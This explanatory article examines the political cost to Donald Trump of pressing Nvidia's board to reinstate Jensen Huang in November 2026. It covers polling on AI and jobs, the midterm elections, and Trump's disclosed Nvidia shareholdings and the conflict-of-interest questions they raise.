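# The political cost to Donald Trump of backing Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

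## How Huang lost and regained his post

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for artificial intelligence chips. He resigned on 12 November 2026, days after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife with a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Donald Trump pressed the directors to do so. Trump took credit for the decision in a CNBC interview the same day, and commentators soon argued that his intervention would hurt him politically.

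How much backing Huang hurt Trump politically, if at all, depends partly on what Trump and his officials did in those eleven days. Reporters have pieced together most of what happened but still disagree on some of it, including whether Trump joined the board's meeting by telephone.

### Nvidia and its chips

Huang has been Nvidia's president, chief executive and a director since its founding in 1993, according to QEPrize's *Jensen Huang*. The company's best-known product, the graphics processing unit (GPU), dates from 1999 and sold first to gamers. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which both drawing moving images and training AI models require. This is how Nvidia went from making parts for gaming PCs to being the main supplier to the AI industry. Nvidia also develops software for its hardware. McLaughlin and Gardizy's *Nvidia*, an organisation chart last updated in April 2025,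 mentions CUDA, the language developers use to program the chips.

Nvidia has partnerships with many of the companies that buy its chips, and has invested in them, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, a report for the Associated Press (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Trouble at Nvidia can therefore affect its customers too. US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China and some other destinations, so who gets Nvidia's products is a matter of national security as well as trade.

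Nvidia also depended on Huang to an unusual degree. McLaughlin and Gardizy counted roughly 40 managers reporting directly to him in 2025, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security*, puts the number at up to 60. She adds that the board had no clear succession plan and that the company had never employed a chief compliance officer, the executive who checks that a firm obeys the law.

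### The affair and the resignation

The businesswoman is Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. The Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls by sending such chips to China. Rogelberg values the allegedly smuggled goods at $7.5 billion or more. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the espionage allegation against Alice Huang is unresolved, according to the newsletter *Live Updates* (Evans, 2026).

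The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspect her of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Attorney General Todd Blanche, however, told reporters in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy (Huamani and Madhani).

None of this is an accusation that Jensen Huang spied for anyone. Nvidia's statements refer to reporting that he was the "target" of a foreign intelligence effort, which would make him its victim. He publicly admitted to having been "unfaithful", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). But he had denied to the board that there was anything improper about his relationship with Alice Huang, according to a Wired report cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia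 Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters report that he had had intimate relationships with two Nvidia employees.

It is not clear which of these matters ended his tenure, or how freely he left. Nvidia announced on 12 November that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, and gave no reason. Trump later told CNBC that the board had probably forced him out. The law professor Ann Lipton, whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks the directors had a strong motive to do so. She argues that they could otherwise have been personally liable for failing in their oversight or for acquiescing in securities fraud.

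Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. The board appointed Harvey C. Jones, an entrepreneur and venture investor, as its first chairman and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

Some reports count twelve days between Huang's departure and his return, although the announcements were eleven days apart. These reports probably count from 11 November. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) cites a company filing as showing that the board accepted the resignation that day, a day before telling the public.

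### From refusal to lobbying

Huang's friends began lobbying within hours of his resignation, the Financial Times reported. Drawing on that account, Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*, names two of them, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood. One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. Kress, who was running the company, had no part in the talks. Supporters also set up an online petition for his return, signed by current and former staff, investors and Elon Musk.

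Trump's first remarks were mild. On 16 November, when reporters asked whether Nvidia should reinstate Huang, he answered "I would not mind that" and said that Huang had learned a lesson. He also doubted the espionage story, saying "I don't know that she is a spy." *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) places these remarks at the start of a week in which the president's support became steadily more explicit.

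The board seemed to be moving against Huang's return. Huang had posted that he would be "honored" to come back if the company asked, but on 17 November Jones told investors on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

The directors were divided despite that refusal. Semafor reported the same day that a faction of them kept pushing for Huang's return. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*, adds that Huang's opponents on the board then lost a leading candidate for the job when Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, signed a new contract with Arm. The vote the following weekend was unanimous, but only some directors had wanted Huang back all along, while the others had fewer and fewer alternatives.

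Trump spent part of the week in China, where he discussed Huang with President Xi Jinping. On Friday 20 November, back at the White House, he told a press briefing that he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". He said Xi had called Huang a brilliant man. Over the next three days, Trump and his officials went beyond commenting on a friend's misfortune and tried to get the board to change its mind, an effort Trump later called "my intervention".

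### Vance and the two assurances

After returning from China, Trump asked Vance, who had come to office with close ties to Silicon Valley, to talk to Huang. The fullest account comes from Maggie Haberman, Jonathan Swan and Julian E. Barnes of the New York Times, whose reporting Stanciuc summarises. Vance spoke privately with Huang over the weekend of 21 and 22 November. He tried to obtain two assurances for the board, one that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat and another that he faced no criminal charges. Very few senior officials knew about these talks.

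ABC News' *Trump administration assured Nvidia Huang wasn't facing criminal charges, sources say* (2026) also reports, citing the network's own sources, that senior officials gave the board both assurances. Representatives of Vance and Huang declined to comment to the Times.

Directors would understandably want such promises. They had parted with Huang less than two weeks earlier, amid a story about espionage, while investigators were looking into where Nvidia's chips had gone. If they took him back and the government then indicted him or declared him a security risk, shareholders would question the board's judgment. Lipton told Rogelberg that Huang's return became "inevitable" once the directors no longer felt legally exposed. The government had given them its word on two points, which they could cite if anyone later accused them of ignoring a danger. Nobody has quoted an official promising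 them immunity, so Rogelberg reads too much into Trump's words when he describes them as seemingly a guarantee that the board would be exempt from liability.

Trump saw the same risk for himself. He told the Times that he had first checked with Blanche and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, because he could not back Huang and then "all of a sudden have somebody get indicted".

Accounts differ on how much the government promised about criminal matters. ABC's sources spoke only of Huang not facing charges, which leaves open an investigation that might lead to charges later. Trump went further in his social media post of 23 November, writing that, according to Blanche, the government had no evidence of "any unlawful conduct" by Huang. In the CNBC interview, whose transcript appears in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he went further still and said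 officials felt Huang "was exonerated", then added that he did not know what word to use. The narrowest account, that Huang would not face charges, is the safest to rely on because two news organisations have it from people who knew of the talks. Trump also qualified the assurance given to the board on national security with the words "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot".

### The vote and the disputed telephone call

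On Sunday 22 November Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, calling it "the best thing for the company, and also, for the U.S.A." He spoke to Huang that day and said Huang had promised to work harder than before. The directors met late that night and voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

Trump nearly revealed Huang's return early. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he told a PBS correspondent by phone on Monday morning, moments before the company's announcement, that Huang was "back where he should be". When she asked what he meant, he softened this to "he will be soon hopefully".

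Nvidia's announcement admitted, as companies rarely do, that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and that, on the basis of that input, it was confident that Huang's return "poses no national security risk". Newsroom America reported that the board's statement described Trump as having pressed for the decision, but the statement does not name him or any other official. Nvidia also did not mention criminal charges, so the second assurance is known only from the press and from Trump. The company said the board had also based its vote on a series of meetings with Huang, which satisfied it about his "candor" and his ability to lead. The word "candor" suggests that his truthfulness with the directors had been part of the trouble.

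Semafor reported that Trump dialled in to the meeting to argue for Huang's return, hours before the announcement. The report relied on anonymous sourcing, and later summaries disagree on the number of sources. Stanciuc attributes it to "people familiar with the matter", while Mollman attributes it to a single person. The White House confirmed that Trump had been "totally involved", which could include a call to the meeting but does not establish that he made one. Trump told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly" and that he had convinced the directors. When it came to the meeting itself, he would say only that he "was represented", and he would not name the person who spoke for him. He also said that he did not know the board's members, except perhaps one.

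These statements can all be true, since Trump could have telephoned directors on one occasion and had somebody else speak for him on another. Trump said on the record that he was in contact with the board, and there is little reason to doubt him. Semafor reported that he joined the decisive meeting, which he has neither confirmed nor denied.

It is also unclear when Trump first approached the board. He said it had been "a lot easier to convince them yesterday" than "a week and a half ago", because Nvidia's shares had fallen in the meantime. Taken literally, this would mean that he or his officials had already tried to persuade the board around the time of the resignation, well before his public campaign. But he speaks loosely about dates, and no reporter has described an approach that early.

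Trump's support may not have been decisive. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, quoted by Newsroom America, argued that the board had no other options left, both because Huang had failed to prepare the company for life without him and because the president supported him. That seems right but incomplete. A divided board with no successor might eventually have given way without Washington's help, but it would not have had the two assurances, which only the government could supply. Trump claimed full credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to Huamani and Madhani. That claim would make it hard for him to disown the decision if it turned out badly.

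Huang returned on somewhat different terms. Jones remained chairman, and Kress went back to serving only as finance chief. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the suspected intelligence effort against Huang, who says he supports the investigation. A second committee now oversees export controls and national security, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Inquiries by federal agencies, the state of California and Congress continued.

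Democrats had just won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. They take control in January 2027.

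## AI wealth and voters' fears about jobs

Political Wire's *The High Political Cost of Trump's Loyalty to Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes three paragraphs of a Wall Street Journal news analysis with the same headline, which was published within four days of Huang's return. According to the quoted paragraphs, Trump has staked his second term on the idea that "what is good for artificial-intelligence companies is good for America", and his push for Huang was one of several actions that ally him with industry leaders who are growing enormously rich. Those leaders face a backlash from voters, who worry that AI will damage their job prospects and that politicians are giving special deals to themselves and to insiders. In this account, the distrust extends to Trump and adds to his other troubles as Congress prepares to investigate his administration's dealings with Nvidia.

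The weak point is the assumption that Trump would inherit voters' resentment of the AI industry. Voters could resent the industry, and Trump could be close to it, without him losing anything more as a result. The three paragraphs contain no figures on this.

The Washington Post had made a similar argument on 14 November, two days after Huang resigned. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Scandal Hits Trump’s Political Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Post called the affair an explosive problem for the White House because it combined several issues that had just helped Democrats win Congress. The Post wrote that voters had revolted against Trump's handling of the economy and were also concerned about AI, data centres, competition from China and favours for billionaires.

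Trump had not yet said anything in public about Huang returning. If the Post was right, he already had a problem before he did anything to help Huang, and the intervention hurt him only to the extent that it made that problem worse. The Journal's analysis is more useful than the Post's for judging the intervention because it deals with something Trump chose to do.

Peter Baker of the New York Times went further on 6 December. He wrote that Trump had "misjudged the politics of the Nvidia case" and had failed to see how explosive it would be to give "a billionaire tech lord" a free pass, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Badly Misjudges the Politics of Jensen Huang Case* (2026). Baker put at least as much weight on hostility to China in both parties, which has little to do with jobs. Three leading newspapers saw the affair as a political liability, but their agreement is not evidence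 of what voters think.

### Trump's bet on the AI industry

The quoted paragraphs do not name the other actions the Journal had in mind, but comparable reporting describes several that show Trump's alliance with the industry. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at preventing states from regulating AI, days after Huang had urged lawmakers to oppose state rules, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang—for Now*. The same month he approved the sale of Nvidia's second-most-powerful AI chip to China. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes a White House accord that Trump and the largest AI companies had signed by 1 October 2026. The accord relies on voluntary safeguards, testing by the companies themselves and third-party reviews, with no new federal mandates.

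Trump also defended the industry loudly. When voters turned against AI and data centres, he told them not to "kill the golden goose" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). In September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for the opposition. Calls by the leaders of all the major AI companies for slower development and urgent federal legislation had prompted that outburst, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

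That complicates the Journal's account. Trump opposed new rules more than AI executives did, so he was not simply doing what they asked on regulation, and a voter who wanted rules had more reason to be annoyed with him than with them. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Yet 74% of Americans lack trust in those executives, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Basu quotes. The two findings are compatible, since people often believe a warning from somebody they would not trust to act on it.

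Before Huang resigned, Basu wrote that Trump and the industry had bet that they could become inseparable "without making each other even more toxic", and that they would now share the political damage from every failure or backlash. If spending on chips and data centres brings fast growth, Trump can claim some of the credit, but the returns are unproven. Basu cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure spending by 2032, and an analysis showing that the largest cloud companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI had brought in.

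Commentators with different politics agree that Trump has staked a great deal on AI. The economist Paul Krugman, a critic of the president, argued in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* (2026) that Trump keeps promoting AI because he has nothing else left. Spiering (2026) argued in the American Conservative article *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* that the president's economic vision increasingly rests on his relationship with Huang.

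Politicians could easily use Huang as a symbol of AI wealth. Forbes put his fortune at $169.9 billion on 31 July 2026, a figure that the campaign group Revolving Door Project cites in its profile of him. Nvidia was the first company to exceed $5 trillion in market value. Huang also answers the industry's critics, including those who warn of job losses. "I would advocate that everybody use AI," he said in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in June.

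Whether the public resents these men individually is less clear. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, published a survey of 1,800 registered voters conducted from 17 to 19 December 2025. It found that 34% viewed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favourably and 49% unfavourably, but 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. If so many voters had no view of the best-known AI executive, associating with one would not automatically have hurt a president.

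### Fear for jobs and measured losses

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March 2026, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that advances in AI were likely to lead to fewer job opportunities. In Tech Oversight's survey three months earlier, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce jobs.

A poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, found that eight in ten adults said the government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

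These answers don't show that voters are worried about their own job prospects, as the Journal described. Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities in general, and people can expect a bad labour market without expecting to suffer in it. Protecting workers is also easy to favour when the question mentions no trade-off. The polls show that pessimism about AI and jobs is widespread, but not how much of it is personal or strong enough to change a vote.

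There is much less evidence of actual job losses. Krugman wrote in mid-September that there was so far little evidence of the massive job losses or soaring productivity that industry leaders had predicted, though he added that it was still early. Much of the fear is about what AI may do to jobs later, so the lack of measured losses would not necessarily calm voters.

Younger Americans are much more hostile to AI than older ones. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, AI's net favourability was minus 44 among men aged 18 to 34 and minus 41 among women of that age, compared with plus 2 among men over 50. Worry about finding a first job is one plausible explanation. The same article cites estimates that AI could eventually create more jobs than it destroys, but that would do little to reassure graduates looking for work now.

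Public opinion of AI can also improve. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats, found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. More than 46% use AI every week, so a politician who praises it is defending something that many voters like or use.

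The Journal also objected to special deals for insiders. Trump's own Nvidia shares and the company's donation towards his White House ballroom are concrete grounds to suspect such a deal. Quinnipiac's finding on trust in AI executives is only an approximate measure of that suspicion, because a person can distrust an executive without believing that he has struck a corrupt bargain with the president.

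### What voters think of Trump's AI policy

Three surveys asked directly about Trump's record on AI. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's UMass Poll published *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) on 14 September. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results, followed within days. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relays the Independent's report of a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters.

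| Source | When | Respondents | What it measured | Favourable to Trump | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Whether he has handled AI well or poorly | 23% | 57% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Approval of his "handling of AI policy" | 19% | 52% |
| EconoTimes, on Reuters/Ipsos | November 2026, reported on 18 November | Registered voters | Approval of his handling of AI | 26% | 56% |

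Trump's net ratings on AI (favourable minus unfavourable) in the three polls were minus 34, minus 33 and minus 30. These results are close for polls with different wording and samples, and leave little doubt that voters disliked his AI policy. But none of the three can show how his intervention affected opinion, because he was already this unpopular on AI before Nvidia's board took Huang back. UMass Poll had found 7 points fewer calling his handling poor in March, so opinion was turning against him long before the affair.

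*Trump and AI* does not name its pollster. The most likely candidate is the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation of the technology. The sample description in *Trump and AI* closely follows the one in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a separate June survey that also had 1,007 respondents, and the institute describes its method in much the same words in *New Polling* (2026). However, *National AI Toplines* (2025), published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, has the same layout. One contractor may have served both organisations, so the identification remains a guess.

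Whoever ran it, the September survey is the most revealing of the three because it also asked about Trump's performance as president, which 37% approved of and 61% disapproved of. It gives the Journal less support than his net approval suggests. His net approval was 9 points lower on AI than overall, but the share who disapproved was also 9 points lower. His net rating was worse on AI because 29% were not sure about his AI policy, while only 2% were not sure about his presidency.

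Uncertainty about Trump's AI policy was greatest among Republicans. While 77% of them approved of him as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Krugman, looking at the UMass figures, wrote that a large part of Trump's base was deserting him on AI, with a quarter of Republicans disapproving. "Hesitating" would describe the Republicans in the September survey better, since many like the president but are undecided about his AI policy, and they may yet follow his lead.

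They do disagree with Trump about priorities in AI. Asked what mattered most, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Among all respondents, the split was 76% to 12%, and 55% believed Trump put innovation first. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

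If distrust of AI were rubbing off on Trump, it might also be expected to reach his party. On this the polls conflict:

- In March, 20% of voters in the survey reported by The Washington Times thought Republicans better on AI and 19% preferred Democrats. Another 24% saw little difference.
- In mid-September the New York Times and Siena found a small Republican lead on handling AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called it the poll's only silver lining for the party.
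- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. Rasmussen's polls have often been kinder to Republicans than other companies' have.
- Navigator Research found a small Democratic lead in October, with many respondents trusting neither party or unsure whom to trust.

Neither party probably had a clear advantage on AI by the autumn. Even in September, when Trump's net rating on AI was below minus 30, a respectable poll found his party slightly ahead on the issue. Voters apparently had not settled on his AI policy as a reason to prefer Democrats.

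AI's share of the political damage is also hard to isolate because Trump had so many other problems. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI alongside the Iran war and tariffs among the positions that put him at odds with voters. People who disapprove of him on all three may be expressing general disapproval of him rather than a specific objection to his position on AI.

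### AI in the midterm elections

The main objection to the Journal's argument is that people may dislike a policy without letting it decide their vote. The midterms are the best available test of this, although an indirect one. Americans voted on 3 November, nine days before Huang resigned, so the results cannot reflect any reaction to the intervention, but they can show whether AI was the kind of issue that loses a president votes.

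*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. Republicans' campaigning on these issues suggests they saw some danger in Trump's position, but it also gave worried voters a way to stay with the party.

Very few people voted chiefly on AI. When the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name the issue that mattered most in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Yet many voters were worried about it. In January, the AI Policy Institute had found that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its potential growth, while 19% were more excited.

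After the vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. This judgment deserves some weight because Transformer had argued for months that Trump's position on AI was bad politics, and so had an incentive to conclude that AI had decided the election.

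Other outlets put more weight on AI. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology, and the Post listed AI and data centres among voters' concerns.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because an open question about the most important issue probably understates concern about AI. Somebody who fears losing a job to a machine may well answer "jobs" or "the economy". Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) similarly argued in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably touched on issues that did determine votes, including the economy, corruption and a feeling that government serves the wealthy over everyone else. The Journal listed the same grievances. If AI mainly intensifies them, the intervention could hurt Trump even though hardly anybody would call it an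 AI issue. But nobody could then measure the effect, because the people concerned already had reasons to vote against his party.

Data centres are the exception. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them, Hashim reported, and Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. A year earlier, anger over electricity bills linked to data centres had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey, according to Fortune (2025).

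Many people in Trump's coalition oppose data centres. UMass Poll found 65% of Americans against having one in their own community and 11% in favour. Republicans were opposed by 52% to 18%, and even Trump's strongest supporters by 42% to 25%. Fewer Republicans object when asked about the country as a whole. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026), a survey from 13 to 16 November, found that 61% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans thought new data centres were bad for the country. Many Republicans seem to object more to having a data centre nearby than to the industry itself.

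Basu noted that Trump had dismissed warnings that data centres would hurt Republicans in the midterms. Trump seems to have been wrong, at least locally, but this evidence fits the Journal's argument poorly. People who told UMass Poll that they opposed a data centre nearby mainly cited its use of natural resources and land, disruption, higher bills and general distrust of AI. Fear for jobs was not a main reason. The clearest case of AI changing votes therefore involves grievances that Huang's return does not worsen, even if Nvidia's chips fill the data centres.

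Campaign funding also suggested that the AI industry was on the defensive. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend without limit), started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives to discourage AI regulation. It then reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety became a major source of campaign funds, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

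AI safety groups and industry-backed groups both had an interest in how people explained the result. Before the election, the safety groups insisted that AI would move votes, and the industry-backed groups accused them of preparing to take credit for wins that had other causes. Neither politicians nor pollsters can settle that argument. If enough politicians believe that being close to AI billionaires loses elections, they will distance themselves from Trump over Huang whether or not the belief is true, and he will lose support within his party that surveys of voters would not measure.

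Any loss of votes would fall on other Republicans, since Trump cannot run for president again. Voters may also blame different politicians than the Journal's reasoning suggests. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge politicians on whether they managed to do anything about AI, and think Democrats will face the closest scrutiny because they will have controlled Congress.

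## Trump's Nvidia shares and the charge of insider deals

When Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, he apparently owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock. A year earlier the company had given $25 million towards the ballroom he is building at the White House.

A conflict of interest arises when somebody who decides on behalf of others also stands to gain or lose personally, even if the decision is sound. Huang's return may have been good for the country, as Trump says, but voters can see only what Trump did and who gained, not his reasons. Without the shares, the argument would have been about whether Nvidia needed Huang and whether a president should meddle in such things. Because of the shares, critics can skip that argument, and Trump cannot prove that he would have done the same for a company in which he had no money.

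### What the filings show

Trump's latest annual disclosure valued his Nvidia stock at at least $12.5 million at the end of 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target* (Cooper and Kinnard, 2026). The top of the range was $58 million. Kadoa's *Who in Washington Owns and Trades Nvidia Stock*, a page that tracks politicians' trades, converts this range to between 67,000 and 311,000 shares at the year-end closing price. A year earlier, the stake was worth $615,000 to $1.3 million, according to a CNBC analysis summarised in *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026).

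The range is so wide because the federal forms use value bands instead of exact amounts. One of Trump's transaction reports, the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278-T* (2026), lists one sale, for example, only as $100,001 to $250,000. Adding up these bands produces totals that look more exact than they are. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Trump's accounts bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September 2026, two months before Huang resigned. Those totals match four purchases: one of $100,001 to $250,000, one of $50,001 to $100,000 and two of $1,001 to $15,000. EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026) counts five Nvidia trades that month, so the fifth was presumably a sale.

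The size of Trump's Nvidia stake in November can only be estimated. Kadoa counts 28 purchases in 2026, worth $5.1 million to $16.7 million, and 15 sales, worth $4.4 million to $12 million, in reports that run to 24 September, so the stake could have grown or shrunk. The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026) reports a Washington Post estimate of $13 million to $62 million at the end of August. *特朗普账户103次买卖英伟达股票 涉资最高9750万美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 金融界, reports a CNBC estimate of $4.5 million to $57.7 million for mid-November. CNBC's low figure probably reflects both the largest sales that the reported ranges allow and the fall in the share price. The $12.5 million figure is therefore sound for the end of 2025 but is not a minimum for the day Trump intervened.

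Some coverage was less careful. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) reported that he holds "tens of millions" of dollars' worth, which is possible but not established. The headline of Shalev's *Trump's Nvidia Stake Jumps To $80.5 Million* (2026) is wrong. The article explains that $80.5 million is a New York Times count of the most that Trump's accounts could have spent on Nvidia stock and debt since January 2025, without subtracting sales. The wide bands hurt Trump because critics can quote the top figure. He could end the guessing by publishing the number of shares he holds.

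### Who runs the accounts

White House spokesperson Davis Ingle said that outside financial institutions run Trump's portfolio with computer models that copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). He said that neither Trump nor his family can influence what the institutions buy or when. Copying an index could explain the size of the stake, since Nvidia is so valuable that any portfolio copying a broad index would hold a lot of it. ABC News adds that the shares are a small part of what Trump owns.

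The arrangement is still looser than the blind trusts recent presidents used, which keep owners from knowing what they hold. Much of Trump's wealth is in a revocable trust in his own name, with his son Donald Trump Jr. as sole trustee, The Dispute Index reports. The filings do not make clear which accounts or people handled the trades, according to WRTV (2026). In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia asked Trump to name the managers (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

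Critics also point to the timing of some trades. Trump's accounts bought $5 million to $25 million of Nvidia stock a week after he confirmed a deal on the company's China sales in August 2025. They bought up to $1 million more on 6 January 2026, a week before the Commerce Department eased licensing for the H200, a chip Trump had approved for sale to China in December. On 18 May they sold $500,001 to $1 million, five days after Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly briefed Trump on Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Trump denies having heard this.

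These coincidences are weaker evidence than they look. CNBC counted at least 103 Nvidia trades in 20 months, or about one every four trading days, so some were bound to fall close to almost any decision about chips. In one case, the accounts sold up to $1 million of Nvidia stock four days before Trump announced the H200 approval, which was bad timing for anyone with inside knowledge. CNBC found no evidence in the disclosures that he directed any of the trades.

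The White House's reply addresses the charge that Trump trades on what he knows as president, but it is much less useful against the charge about Huang. Independent managers stop a president from choosing shares to profit from his own decisions, but he can still make decisions that raise the value of shares he already owns. He could escape that suspicion only if he did not know what he owned, and he can hardly claim that. The Deep Dive's *Ethics Filing Reveals President Bought AI Chip, Defense Stocks* (2026) reports that on 8 May he certified a filing that listed a large Nvidia purchase. The Post and CNBC had both published estimates of his stake on 16 November, four days before he began lobbying in earnest.

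### What the law asks of a president

A federal criminal statute bars executive branch officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances, but it does not apply to the president, according to The Dispute Index. A cabinet secretary with the same shares would normally have had to stay out of any official decision affecting Nvidia, but Trump did not have to.

The STOCK Act of 2012 requires Trump to report a trade within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after it happened. He has repeatedly missed those deadlines and paid late fees, according to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026). He also acknowledged in his annual report that an earlier one had "inadvertently omitted" licensing agreements for Trump-branded watches, sneakers and fragrances.

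The Office of Government Ethics reviews these reports but cannot compel corrections or prosecute anyone. JURIST explains that enforcement rests with the Justice Department, which the president's appointees run. Because the law does so little to restrain a president's investments, the practical checks are Congress, the press and voters. The shares are therefore a political problem for Trump even if he has complied with every rule on conflicts of interest.

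### What 23 November was worth to him

If Trump held 67,000 shares, the minimum implied by his annual report, he gained roughly $2.6 million on 23 November. The shares had closed at $125.53 on 20 November, the last trading day before Huang's return, according to Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Trump personally profited from reinstatement of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. At that price 67,000 shares were worth $8.4 million, and they rose by about 31% on 23 November. Applying that rise to $12.5 million would overstate the gain, because the shares had lost about a third of their value since the end of 2025.

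This assumes that purchases and sales since December had cancelled out, and that the whole rise was due to Huang's return. It is also a gain on paper, since nobody knows whether Trump's managers sold. The same arithmetic gives quite different results for other holdings within the published estimates:

| Assumed holding | Shares | Value on 20 November | Gain on 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC's low estimate | 28,700 | $3.6 million | $1.1 million |
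| Annual report, minimum | 67,000 | $8.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Annual report, maximum | 311,000 | $39.0 million | $12.1 million |
| CNBC's high estimate | 367,500 | $46.1 million | $14.3 million |

*How Trump may have profited from Huang's return to Nvidia*, a PBS segment by Landers (2026), reported the next day that Trump may have benefited "to the tune of millions of dollars". The $2.6 million fits that description, as does every case in the table except the lowest.

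Legum and colleagues call it "uncontestable" that Trump profited. They also estimate that the earlier fall, from 28 October to 20 November, had cost him $18.2 million if his holding was in the middle of the range, and $33.6 million if it was at the top. A loss of $33.6 million would require about 374,000 shares, well above the 311,000 they cite, so they may have added purchases made in 2026. With 311,000 shares he would have lost about $28 million.

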